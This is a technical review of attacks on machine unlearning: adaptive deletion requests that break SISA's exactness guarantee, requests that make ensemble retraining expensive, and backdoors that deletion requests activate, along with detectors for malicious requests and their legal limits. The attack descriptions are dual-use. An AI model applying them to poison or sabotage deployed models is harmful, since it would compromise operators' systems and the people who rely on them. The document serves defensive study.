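Some ensembles divide the data by class. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* describes one such design, ARCANE. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to delete a whole class by retraining only the shard that holds it. If each class has its own shard, all 450 deleted truck images come from the training data of a single base model, which loses a tenth of its truck images. The other base models have not trained on trucks, so they cannot correct its mistakes.

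## Requests chosen after watching the model

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that SISA's deletion guarantee can fail when people choose what to delete after seeing the model's outputs. Such requests, which the paper calls adaptive, need not be malicious. For example, people may ask for deletion because security researchers have published an attack that identifies people like them in the training data.

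### Two versions of the guarantee

Retraining a SISA ensemble from scratch means drawing a new random split into shards as well as training new base models. When the requests are fixed in advance, SISA matches this exactly. For every set E of possible ensembles,

Pr[unlearned ensemble ∈ E] = Pr[retrained ensemble ∈ E]

This holds because removing records without looking at the split leaves the other records randomly split.

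For adaptive requests, Gupta and colleagues use a more general condition. With probability at least 1 − γ over the requests, every set E must satisfy

Pr[unlearned ensemble ∈ E | requests] ≤ e^α · Pr[retrained ensemble ∈ E] + β

The left-hand side is now conditional on the requests, because they may contain information about the split. If α, β and γ are all zero, the unlearning is exact. Larger values allow a larger gap between the two distributions.

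### A counterexample with nine pairs

SISA randomly splits the training data once. The ensemble's outputs depend on the split, so they can reveal something about it. If people use that information to choose which records to delete, the remaining records are no longer split at random, and SISA never redraws the split to correct this.

In Gupta and colleagues' counterexample, every training record appears exactly twice and the data is split into three shards. Each base model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for records in its shard and a blank answer for all others. If the two copies of a record are in different shards, two of the three base models return the correct label and the vote is correct. If both copies are in the same shard, two blank answers outvote the correct one. The copies land in different shards two times out of three, so with nine pairs the ensemble would typically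 classify six correctly and three wrongly.

The adversary sees only the ensemble's final labels and requests the deletion of all 12 records that the ensemble classified correctly. The three remaining pairs each have both copies in one shard, so the ensemble gets all six remaining records wrong. An ensemble retrained on those six records would get two thirds of them right on average, and would get all six wrong with probability (1/3)³, or 1 in 27. With ten remaining pairs, the probability of getting them all wrong would be 1 in 59,049. The gap grows with the number of pairs, and Gupta and colleagues prove that no value of α is large enough to cover it when β and γ are below 1/4.

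The harm is a false claim of exact deletion. The operator has removed the requested records, and no current base model was trained on them, but the operator would still be wrong to certify that the ensemble is equivalent to a retrained one.

The guarantee can also fail when deletions leave the ensemble more accurate than a retrained one would usually be. Suppose only the people whose records the ensemble got wrong ask for deletion. The six remaining pairs all have their copies in different shards, so the ensemble classifies every remaining record correctly. The guarantee fails because a retrained ensemble would do so only about 9 per cent of the time, or (2/3)⁶.

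A weaker definition of exactness avoids the problem. S K and colleagues call a model causally exact if the computation that produced it never used the deleted samples, and they guarantee this for their extension of SISA. Both ensembles in the example would meet this definition, because it does not compare them with retrained ensembles.

### Experiments with two and six shards

Gupta and colleagues also tested ensembles of small neural networks on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, using two or six shards of 6,000 to 8,000 images each. In these tests, the operator publishes every base model, not just the result of the vote. Neural networks are often overconfident about images they have trained on, so the attacker guesses that each training image belongs to the shard whose base model is most confident of the correct label. The attacker then deletes the images assigned to half of the shards,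 which removes about half of the training data.

After the deletions, Gupta and colleagues compared the average accuracy of the targeted base models with that of the others. In a retrained ensemble, the targeted group would be less accurate half the time, because the new split would treat all shards alike. The table gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, based on 300 runs, for how often the targeted group was less accurate after the deletions.

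| Data set | Shards | Shard guessed correctly | Correct by chance | Targeted models less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 65.5% | 50% | 94.7–98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 30.3% | 16.7% | 89.0–95.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 59.7% | 50% | 97.6–99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 24.8% | 16.7% | 81.9–89.9% |
| MNIST | 2 | 54.0% | 50% | 92.7–97.6% |
| MNIST | 6 | 20.1% | 16.7% | 84.9–92.2% |

Even poor guesses broke the guarantee. On MNIST with two shards, the attacker guessed correctly only 54 per cent of the time. If the guesses were equally good for both shards, the targeted shard would lose about 3,240 of its 6,000 images and the other about 2,760. The model trained on the targeted shard was still the less accurate one in about 95 per cent of runs.

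The accuracy of the whole ensemble also fell, from 97.1 to 96.2 per cent on MNIST with two shards and from 57.2 to 50.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 with six. But losing half the training data would probably lower accuracy whichever images the attacker chose, so these figures do not measure the effect of the attacker's choice.

There is less evidence about attacks on services that publish only the winning label. Apart from the lookup tables, Gupta and colleagues tested one such ensemble, trained on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 split into three shards. Each base model gave the label of the closest image in its shard, or no answer if none was close enough. The attacker deleted images that the ensemble had classified correctly. After 200 or more deletions, accuracy on the remaining images differed measurably from that of a retrained ensemble. Gupta and colleagues did not try this version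 of the attack on neural networks.

### Hiding the split

The operator could restore the guarantee by redrawing the split after every request, but this would require retraining every base model, which SISA is designed to avoid. Gupta and colleagues instead use differential privacy to limit what the published outputs reveal about the split. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one item of its input raises the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Differential privacy usually protects people's records, but here it protects each shard's random seed, which determines the records the shard receives and any randomness in training its base model.

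The proof requires independent seeds, so Gupta and colleagues change how SISA forms its shards. Each shard includes each record with a fixed probability, such as 1/S for S shards, independently of the other shards. A record can therefore be in several shards or in none. With nine shards and a probability of 1/9, about 35 per cent of records would be in no shard, which could itself lower accuracy.

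Their theorem covers ensembles whose published outputs, taken together, are (ε, δ)-differentially private in the S seeds, with ε at most 1/2 and δ smaller than ε. Such an ensemble satisfies the condition for adaptive requests with

α = O(ε²S + S√(δ/ε))

β = γ = O(√(e^(−ε²S) + S√(δ/ε)))

where O(·) leaves out constant factors. If the outputs reveal little about the seeds, requests based on those outputs cannot reveal much either. The split therefore remains close to random even for someone who knows the requests, and the guarantee for fixed requests still holds approximately.

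The theorem guarantees little for a small ensemble. With nine shards and the largest permitted ε, ε²S is 2.25. In the proof, β and γ are then each at least e^(−1.125), or about 0.32, so the condition may fail almost a third of the time. Reducing both to 0.05 requires at least 24 shards, which raises ε²S to about 6. If the constant omitted from the formula for α were 1, some outcomes could then be about 400 times as likely as under retraining. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the constants make the theorem uninformative in most realistic settings.

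### The price of the noise

One way to hide the split is to add randomness to the vote. Under the exponential mechanism, a standard method, the ensemble picks a label at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε′v/2) for a label with v votes, where ε′ is the privacy loss from one prediction. These losses add up, so the operator has to redraw the split and retrain the whole ensemble after about ε²/(8ε′² ln(1/δ)) predictions.

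For example, with ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the operator could answer only 22 queries before retraining. The answers would also be almost useless, because even if all nine base models chose the same one of two labels, the ensemble would output it only about 51 per cent of the time. A noisy vote therefore needs far more than nine base models to be practical.

In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues instead added noise to the gradients during training, increasing it until their test could no longer distinguish the ensemble from a retrained one. The table gives the ensemble's accuracy before any deletions.

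| Data set | Shards | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with enough noise to defeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 52.1% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 86.3% | 78.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 87.4% | 82.0% |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 6 | 97.8% | 92.3% |

The paper describes the loss of accuracy as modest. That is fair for MNIST with two shards, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about nine points. The noise was much weaker than the theorem requires, so these ensembles have no proven guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with six shards, the attacker still guessed the correct shard 20.5 per cent of the time, slightly more than chance. A better attack might succeed at the same noise level.

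### Aiming at chosen shards

An attacker who can infer the split might also use it to do damage. Gupta and colleagues' experiments show that deletions aimed at guessed shards can weaken the base models trained on them. However, their attacker could delete any training image, whereas a real contributor can withdraw only their own. Gupta and colleagues also did not test whether the attacker could change the ensemble's answer to a chosen input.

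Liu, Wang and colleagues came closer to this with a backdoor attack on five shards, but they told the attacker which shards held the planted samples. No one has tested whether an attacker could infer which shards hold the samples and then carry out such an attack.

Poison is harder to aim at particular shards than deletions are, because the attacker plants it before the operator splits the data. Watching the model could still help the attacker choose which mitigation samples to delete. With nine shards, the attacker could leave the mitigation samples in four of them alone and send fewer requests. This is an inference, and the reduction would be small if the attacker's guesses about the split were as poor as those in the experiments. Planted samples may be easier to locate than ordinary ones, since a base model trained on a wrongly labelled image should be much more confident of that label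 than the other base models are. Knowing the split could also help an attacker force more retraining.

### Whether matching a retrained model is enough

Later work accepts that adaptive requests break SISA's guarantee, but some researchers argue that Gupta and colleagues' stronger guarantee is still inadequate. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) points out that adaptive requests can leave a trace of a deleted record in the remaining data. In its example, the model is the sum of its training data. Two possible data sets, {−2, −1, 2} and {−2, 1, 2}, have sums of −1 and 1. If the sum is negative, people with negative numbers ask for deletion. Otherwise, people with positive numbers do. This leaves {2} from the first data set and {−2} from the second. Anyone who knows how people react can tell from the new sum whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, even though the operator retrained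 perfectly.

Hiding the shard assignment would not prevent this, because the example has no shards. Chourasia and Shah prove that the operator also has to protect the privacy of records still in the training data, so that the outputs reveal little that people could base their deletion requests on. Their method adds noise while training a single model, and they did not test it on an ensemble.

Deleting one person's data can also expose another's. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median of 6, computed from the values 1, 4, 6, 7 and 9. When the person with 9 withdraws, the median, as the paper defines it, becomes 4, which is someone else's value. The paper also constructs a task in which an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole data set by deleting those records one at a time.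 The task is artificial, but the attack works against any unlearning method that perfectly imitates retraining.

Adaptive requests may also do more damage to accuracy. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, trained single models on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, deleted 9,000 of them in batches and retrained from scratch after each batch. Accuracy was 83.2 per cent after random deletions. When they instead deleted the images with the highest estimated value to the model, accuracy was 81.6 per cent if they ranked the images only once and 62.7 per cent if they repeated the ranking as the deletions went on.

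However, they also prove that a group that knows the whole training set gains nothing in principle by waiting to see each retrained model, because it could work out the best set of deletions at the start. The large difference therefore comes from the ranking method, which was only approximate. The proof assumes retraining from scratch. In a SISA ensemble, the group also doesn't know how the data is split, and the published models might reveal this, so waiting could help even a group that knew all the data.

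Some new guarantees still exclude adaptive requests. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) assumes that requests are independent of all the released models. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes a test in which each deletion depends on the previous release. In that test, the unlearned models' errors relative to exact retraining still shrank as the data set grew. But the deletion rule only chose between two randomly selected records at each step, which is much less freedom than Gupta and colleagues' attacker had. The test also did not use an ensemble.

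## Requests that make the ensemble expensive to maintain

An attacker who knows how the data is split can choose deletions that force the operator to retrain as much of the ensemble as possible. Predictions may stay as accurate as before, but the operator loses the reduction in retraining that justified sharding. Researchers have measured the effect of requests that require unusually heavy retraining on random forests and on one extension of SISA. The estimates below for SISA itself are calculated from its published retraining formulas.

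### The cost of a deletion under SISA

Bourtoule and colleagues measure cost by the number of training samples the operator has to process again, after checking that training time grows in proportion to it. Suppose an operator splits N samples evenly over S shards, without slicing, and receives K requests. If the operator handles them one at a time, the expected cost is

(N/S + 1/(2S) − 1)·K − K²/(2S)

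The main term is KN/S, or one shard per request. The other terms are a small correction for samples that are already gone. If the operator collects the requests and handles them together, a shard with several deletions needs retraining only once, and the expected cost is

N·(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

If K deletion requests fall independently and uniformly at random across S shards, the probability that all of them miss a given shard is (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected number of shards to retrain is S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).

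Both formulas assume that each request is equally likely to fall in any shard. Such requests do more damage than honest requests that cluster in a few shards, and Bourtoule and colleagues call this the worst case, but an attacker can do even more damage by sending one request to each shard.

Even random requests soon eliminate the retraining time that sharding saves. With 20 shards, a batch of 60 requests reaches about 19 of them. This is consistent with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the advantage disappears above three requests per shard. In their experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on purchase records, but only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests on ImageNet.

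### Twenty requests aimed at twenty shards

With 20 shards, a batch of 20 random requests reaches 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 12.8 shards on average. An attacker who knows which shard holds each data point can reach all 20 with the same number of requests.

The attacker can raise the cost further by aiming at early slices. If a deleted sample is in slice r of R, the operator has to repeat this share of the base model's training:

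1 − r(r − 1) / (R(R + 1))

With 50 slices, a deletion in the last slice requires repeating 4 per cent of the base model's training, one in the tenth slice requires repeating 96 per cent, and one in the first slice requires repeating all of it. The share rises steeply for earlier slices because a deletion there means repeating the later stages, which use the most data. For a slice chosen at random from R slices, the average share is 2/3 + 1/(3R), or about 67 per cent when R is 50. Slicing therefore speeds up a typical deletion by a factor of at most 1.5.

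The next table combines the two effects for a batch of 20 requests, with 20 shards of 50 slices each. The last column gives the total work as the equivalent number of base models trained from scratch.

| Where the 20 deletions fall | Base models retrained | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| One in each shard, random slices | 20 | 13.5 |
| One in the first slice of each shard | 20 | 20 |

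The case in the last row takes as much computation as retraining the whole ensemble. The attacker needs only 20 deletions to roughly double the computation for the batch, however large the training set is.

Getting samples into the right shards and slices takes more effort. If the operator assigns samples at random, an attacker has to plant about 72 on average to get at least one into every shard, and about 360 to get one into the first ten slices of every shard. The attacker then has to work out which samples landed there. Gupta and colleagues' method for guessing a sample's shard does not identify its slice.

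But an attacker does not need this knowledge if the operator handles requests one at a time. Each randomly placed deletion then takes about 67 per cent of the work of training a base model, so knowing the layout increases the work per request by at most half. An attacker who sent all 360 deletions separately would cause about as much work as training the ensemble 12 times.

### Random forests that retrain only parts of a tree

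*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) describes DaRE, an ensemble without shards. Every tree trains on all the data, so a deletion affects every tree, but usually only a small part of each one needs rebuilding.

A decision tree sorts samples by asking a question at each node, such as whether a person's income is above a threshold. An ordinary node uses the question that best separates the labels. One common measure of this is the Gini index:

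G = Σ (n_b / n) · (1 − Σ p²)

The first sum runs over the two groups that the question creates. n_b is the number of samples in a group, n is the number of samples at the node, and each p is the share of the group with a particular label. G is 0 if each group contains only one label, so the tree uses the question with the lowest G.

DaRE stores the counts needed to calculate G for a limited number of candidate questions at each node. To delete a sample, the operator updates the counts and recalculates the scores without going through the data again. The operator rebuilds the part of the tree below a node only if another question is now better at that node. Brophy and Lowd prove that this unlearning is exact.

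Rebuilding takes the most computation near the top of a tree, where nodes hold the most samples, so DaRE can use random questions in the upper layers. A random node needs rebuilding only if a deletion leaves one of its two groups empty, which rarely happens when the node holds many samples. The tree loses some accuracy, but the ordinary nodes further down recover most of it.

An attacker can look for nodes where two questions are almost tied, since deleting one sample may then change which is best. In the worst case, the question at the root of every tree changes and the operator has to rebuild the whole forest.

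### A search for the most expensive deletion

Brophy and Lowd tested such an attacker on 13 real data sets and one synthetic one. Before each deletion, the attacker drew 1,000 samples at random and chose the one that would cause the most retraining. The table shows how many deletions DaRE completed in the time it took to retrain an ordinary forest once, as a geometric mean over the data sets. The percentages are the loss of predictive performance that Brophy and Lowd allowed when choosing how many upper layers to make random.

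| Version of DaRE | Random deletions | Most costly of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No random nodes | 257 | 52 |
| Random nodes, 0.1% loss allowed | 366 | 79 |
| Random nodes, 0.25% | 494 | 102 |
| Random nodes, 0.5% | 681 | 139 |
| Random nodes, 1% | 1,272 | 263 |

On average, the attacker made deletion take about five times as long in every version. Random nodes did not reduce this ratio, but they made the forest so much faster that the last version handled the attacker's deletions about as quickly as the first handled random ones. The effect varied widely between data sets. The greatest speed-up on any data set fell from 35,856 times to 1,476 times, while the smallest, for forests without random nodes, fell only from 6 times to 5 times.

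This attacker could inspect every tree and delete anyone's data, which an ordinary contributor cannot do. But they planted no data and considered only 1,000 candidates at a time, so a stronger attack may be possible. DaRE also needs a lot of memory. Without random nodes, the forest and its training data took up 6 to 26 times as much memory as an ordinary forest and the same data.

### Planted data that trigger full retraining

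Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, showed that planted data can make deletion slower. They attacked a single linear model that uses certified removal, an approximate method. After each deletion, the operator makes a quick correction to the parameters and adds an estimate of the remaining error to a running total, β:

β ← β + γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖

X is the remaining data, Δθ is the correction to the parameters, and γ is a constant that depends on the loss function. When β passes a fixed limit, the operator has to retrain from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as a quick correction.

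The attacker makes small changes to their own samples before training so that deleting them requires a large update to the model's parameters. On images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, the model normally handled 132 deletions before it had to be retrained. With the attacker's samples, it handled about eight, and its accuracy before the deletions was unchanged at 95.4 per cent. The attack worked equally well when the attacker had only similar data and could not see the operator's training set or model parameters.

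SISA has no such limit. The computation needed for a deletion depends on where the sample is stored, so changing the sample's pixels would not help the attacker. In DaRE, it depends on the data, because samples determine which questions score almost equally well. Planted samples might therefore make DaRE's deletions require more computation, but Brophy and Lowd did not test this.

Marchant and colleagues also varied the strength of regularisation, which keeps a model's parameters small and makes it less sensitive to individual samples. Making the regularisation ten times as strong raised the number of deletions between retrainings under attack from about 8 to 512, but lowered accuracy from 95.5 to 92.0 per cent.

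### Batching and rate limits

Batching limits the damage because no batch can require more computation than training the whole ensemble once. With 20 shards, handling 100 first-slice deletions in a single batch takes at most one full training, instead of the equivalent of five when they are handled one at a time. Bourtoule and colleagues tested batching only with random requests, but this limit follows from how SISA works, so it applies to any attacker.

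The limit is still high compared with the computation that honest requests require. If an operator retrains monthly and receives one honest request a month, each batch takes about 3 per cent of the computation of a full training. An attacker who adds 20 well-aimed deletions every month raises that to 100 per cent. Retraining less often would reduce the computation, but the ensemble would keep using data that honest users had asked to delete for longer, and the law limits that delay.

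None of these studies tested rate limits. A per-account limit would do little against an attack that needs so few deletions, since 20 accounts could send one request each. Marchant and colleagues point out that an attacker can create fake accounts. A limit on total requests would be harder to avoid, but it would also delay honest users, and an attacker could use up the quota.

### Grouping people who are likely to ask for deletion

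Bourtoule and colleagues simulated their variant of SISA that groups the data of people likely to request deletion into a few shards. The simulated company had data from three countries, and people in one were ten times as likely to request deletion as people in the largest. They filled each shard until its expected number of requests reached a fixed level, which produced 19 shards of unequal size. This reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy was 94.4 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent for an even split.

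They assumed that the operator knew the pattern of requests precisely and that this pattern stayed stable, and they did not test the effect of an attacker. An attacker could break this assumption by contributing data from the largest country, where each person was least likely to request deletion, and then requesting its deletion. Based on the simulation's figures, a shard for that country would hold about 11 per cent of the data, whereas 19 equal shards would hold about 5 per cent each. Each of the attacker's deletions would therefore require about twice as much retraining as under an even split.

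S K and colleagues tested their version of grouping, in which base models can learn from one another, so a deletion can force the operator to retrain models whose own shards have lost no data. They used ten shards and ran eight class-based deletion requests in a row, a sequence designed to build up these dependencies. Five of the eight requests forced extra retraining, and two forced the operator to retrain all ten base models. In total, the operator retrained base models 61 times, compared with 48 if it had retrained only those that had lost data.

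That was probably still fewer than under ordinary SISA, where large class-based deletions would likely reach all ten shards every time. The sequence was a stress test, and nobody searched for the requests that would force the most retraining. Grouping also helps less when deletions are scattered. To delete 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the operator still had to retrain eight of the ten base models.

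### Switching off layers instead of retraining

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) proposes S3T, a system that can handle many deletions without retraining. It starts from a pretrained model and adds a small set of parameters to each layer. The operator trains these sets one after another, adding a slice of the shard's data each time. When someone deletes a sample, the operator switches off the parameters trained on its slice and all those trained later. The remaining parameters never depended on the sample, so the unlearning is exact.

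A deletion in the first slice would disable every layer of a base model, so the operator trains B versions of each base model, each with the slices in a different order. After a deletion, the operator uses the version with the most working layers. The system needs full retraining only when no shard has a usable version left.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compare this with a SISA ensemble that falls back on its last usable checkpoint after each deletion, so it has no working base model once every first slice has lost a sample. For random requests, the expected number of deletions before full retraining is roughly

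SISA: S·R·H(S)

S3T: S·R·H(S·min(B, R))

where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With 20 shards, 50 slices and eight versions, this gives about 3,600 deletions for SISA and 5,700 for S3T.

The formulas count random requests, but the proof also shows how many deletions an attacker would need. Against SISA, one deletion in the first slice of each shard is enough, for a total of 20. Against S3T, the attacker has to delete from the first slice of all eight versions in each shard, for a total of 160. That is eight times as many, but still far below the 5,700 expected from random requests. The predictions would probably get worse before the attack was complete, because each deletion can switch off more layers.

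The experiments used random deletion requests. With five shards, 32 slices and eight versions, S3T handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed full retraining. In a test of 1,000 requests on CIFAR-10, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to process the deletions, and full retraining after each request took 25 times as long. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the extra versions before deployment, which the operator has to do even if nobody requests a deletion.

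## Detecting malicious requests and repairing the ensemble

Before any deletion, Zhang and colleagues ran two existing backdoor scanners on models trained on BAU's planted samples, and neither found the backdoor. They then designed two detectors that examine the deletion requests instead. These work better, but they also flag many honest requests. A suspicious score may not give an operator the legal right to refuse a request.

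### Scanning before any deletion

For each label, Neural Cleanse, one of the scanners, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model give that label to images from other classes. If the model has a backdoor, the pattern for the attacker's label should be unusually small. The scanner measures how unusual a pattern's size is with an anomaly index, and an index above 2 means the pattern is more than 95 per cent likely to be an outlier.

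Zhang and colleagues scanned each base model separately and varied the number of shards and slices. The index for the attacker's label averaged 1.062. The highest result for any data set and layout was 1.866, for CIFAR-10 with one shard and three slices.

The other scanner, Randomized Channel Shuffling, randomly shuffles some of a network's filters and measures how much its internal output changes. It relies on the theory that a backdoor depends on only a few filters. For each layout, Zhang and colleagues compared 25 backdoored models with 25 clean ones. The average AUROC was 0.469, slightly worse than chance. On CIFAR-10 with nine slices it was 0.227, meaning the scanner usually rated clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Training differences unrelated to the backdoor may explain this.

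The scanners find little because the backdoor barely works while the mitigation samples are in place. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that reliably changes the label, and the trigger does not yet do that.

Zhang and colleagues did not report scans of the same models after the deletions, so it is unclear whether the scanners can find this trigger once it works. They also averaged the anomaly index over all the base models in an ensemble, which could hide a high index for a base model whose shard received too few mitigation samples. An operator should check the highest index as well.

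### Scanning again after each deletion

Once the mitigation samples are gone, BAU leaves an ordinary backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues expect existing scanners to detect. But the operator would have to scan after every deletion, and Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every label in every base model. GTSRB has 43 labels, so scanning nine base models takes 387 searches. If the attacker sends ten batches of requests that each reach all nine shards, the operator has to run 3,870 searches. Scanning after a request that affects only one shard takes 43, because the operator can skip the unchanged base models.

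A single scan is also not enough against the attack by Song and colleagues, in which the attacker uses a working backdoor and then has some of the poison deleted. They point out that the attacker could request the deletion just before an audit, so operators would need to monitor the model's behaviour and logs continuously.

*DOBEL* (2025) presents a faster scanner built for ensembles. The scanner compares the size of an ensemble's feature vectors with the size of those from specially made test ensembles, and does not need the training data. It identified backdoored ensembles with 98.9 per cent accuracy and took 0.024 milliseconds to classify an ensemble of 50 models. At that speed, an operator could scan after every deletion. However, the abstract mentions no tests on backdoors that mitigation samples hide or that deletions activate. If the feature vectors change only when a backdoor works,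 DOBEL would also miss a BAU backdoor before the deletions activate it.

An operator could also try to remove a possible backdoor without finding it first. Fine-pruning does this by removing neurons that are rarely active on clean images. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* reports a test of this defence on single models with approximate unlearning. After the deletions had activated the backdoor, pruning stopped it only by removing so many neurons that accuracy on clean images also fell substantially.

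### Two ways to score a request

Zhang and colleagues' two detectors score a sample before the operator deletes it. They use only the model's predictions for that sample, so they need very little computation and no knowledge of the trigger.

The first detector measures how uncertain the model is, using the Gini impurity of its predicted probabilities:

Impurity = 1 − Σ P(x)_c²

P(x)_c is the probability the model assigns to class c for sample x. If the model assigns 99 per cent to one class, the impurity is about 0.02. If it splits its prediction 60 to 40 between two classes, the impurity is 0.48. In an ensemble, the operator uses the base model trained on the sample.

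A well-trained model is usually confident about its clean training samples. It should be less confident about mitigation samples, because it also learns from the poison to associate the same square with a different label.

The second detector works only on ensembles. It measures how much the base models disagree about the sample's true label y:

Spread = standard deviation of P_1(x)_y, P_2(x)_y, …, P_S(x)_y

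Base models that did not train on a typical clean image should still recognise its content, so five base models might assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 to the true label, for a spread of 0.01. For a mitigation sample, the base model that trained on it might assign 0.95 while the other four assign between 0.3 and 0.6, for a spread of about 0.2.

The table gives the AUROC of each detector against the trigger attack before any deletions.

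| Data set | Impurity, S = 1 | Impurity, S = 5 | Spread, S = 3 | Spread, S = 5 | Spread, S = 7 | Spread, S = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.829 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.813 |
| GTSRB | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.809 | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.856 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.755 |

The spread averaged 0.812 across all the ensembles. With five shards, it beat impurity on every data set.

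Impurity worked better against the single-image attack. Its AUROC before the deletions was between 0.909 and 1 with one shard, and between 0.840 and 0.977 with five. This is useful because the single-image attack needs so few planted samples that an operator would be unlikely to notice an unusual number of requests. Zhang and colleagues did not test the spread against this attack. They expected it to do badly because even the base model trained on the mitigation sample predicts its label with low confidence.

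Both detectors generally improved as the deletions went on, which is especially useful because the last deletions cause most of the damage. On MNIST with nine shards, the AUROC of the spread rose from 0.829 to 0.961 by the time the attacker had deleted 80 per cent of the mitigation samples. CIFAR-10 was an exception, where the AUROC fell from 0.755 to 0.727.

### Why more shards weaken detection

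BAU needs more planted samples when there are more shards, but the requests also become harder to recognise. Going from one shard to five lowered the AUROC of impurity against the trigger attack by an average of 0.145 according to the paper's text, or 0.140 based on the figures in the table above.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that base models learn the mitigation samples more thoroughly when they train on less other data. On CIFAR-10, going from one shard to five raised the ratio of mitigation samples to clean data from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, which would make the base models more confident about the mitigation samples.

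The spread becomes less useful for detection for a different reason. A base model trained on a small shard is less reliable on images it has not seen, so the base models disagree more about clean samples too, which makes legitimate requests harder to tell from malicious ones.

### When most requests are honest

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if malicious requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are malicious, and that the detector flags 80 per cent of the malicious requests and 20 per cent of the honest ones. It then flags 80 malicious requests and 1,980 honest ones, so fewer than 4 per cent of the flagged requests are malicious.

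AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common malicious requests are. Zhang and colleagues tested equal numbers of clean and mitigation samples. With that mix, 80 per cent of the requests the example detector flags would be malicious.

The example also slightly overstates the spread detector's performance. If the scores of honest and malicious requests follow normal distributions with the same variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.812 can catch about 73 per cent of malicious requests while flagging 27 per cent of honest ones. If the operator raised the threshold until the detector flagged only 1 per cent of honest requests, it would raise 99 false alarms but catch only about 14 of the 100 malicious requests.

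Honest requests may cause more false alarms in practice than in the experiments, where Zhang and colleagues used randomly chosen clean samples to stand in for them. People may be more likely to request deletion if the model has worked badly for them, and the model may be uncertain about their records for the same reason. The detector would then flag honest requests from the people with the best reason to make them.

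Catching only some of the malicious requests could stop BAU, which needs nearly all of its deletions to go through. It would help much less against the attack in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, which needs only a small share of its deletions to go through.

The operator could also look at all the requests from one account together. If the detector normally flags 20 per cent of honest requests, an account with 80 flags out of 100 requests would stand out. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and an attacker could avoid it by using many accounts. An honest person whose photographs are all unusual could also be flagged often.

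### Refusing a lawful request

Zhang and colleagues suggest that after a detector flags a request, the operator either reject it, or carry it out and then scan the new model for a backdoor.

In the example above, rejecting the flagged requests would deny 1,980 honest people a deletion. Article 17 of the GDPR makes no exception to the right to erasure for a high impurity score. Article 12 lets an organisation refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but the organisation has to prove that they are, and a flag that is wrong 96 per cent of the time would be poor evidence. Jasiorski and colleagues say that a model's owner must carry out a request even if the result is unwelcome, and *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), which concerns language models, assumes the same for legitimate requests.

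Carrying out the request and scanning afterwards avoids this problem but may save little computation. With 2,060 flagged requests spread over nine shards, the operator would have to scan every base model anyway. The detector would be more useful if it flagged only a few requests in one or two shards.

### An attacker who knows the detector

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that carefully designed mitigation samples could defeat the impurity detector, and they introduce the spread detector partly for this reason. They did not test either detector against an attacker who tries to evade it.

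*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* suggests how an attacker might evade both. The network that generates its mitigation samples is trained partly to keep the correct label's score at least 5 above the score for the attacker's label. If a sample had exactly this margin and no other label was plausible, the probability of the correct label would be 99.3 per cent and the impurity only about 0.01.

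The attacker measures this margin on a model that has learned the backdoor but has not trained on the mitigation samples. Other base models in an ensemble might therefore also classify these samples confidently, which would keep the spread low. The paper does not test the attack against either detector, so this is an inference. The margin is also only a training objective, and some samples may not reach it on the operator's models.

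Some attacks use deletion requests that contain almost nothing a detector could flag. Arazzi and colleagues request the deletion of only unaltered samples in their attack, and they believe that no defence can fully prevent attacks of this kind. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites their work as evidence that checking the submitted samples may not be enough. Checking that a sample was in the training data would not help an ensemble operator here, but guarantees based on the vote gap might, because they do not require the operator to recognise an attack.

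### Removing altered samples by their gradients

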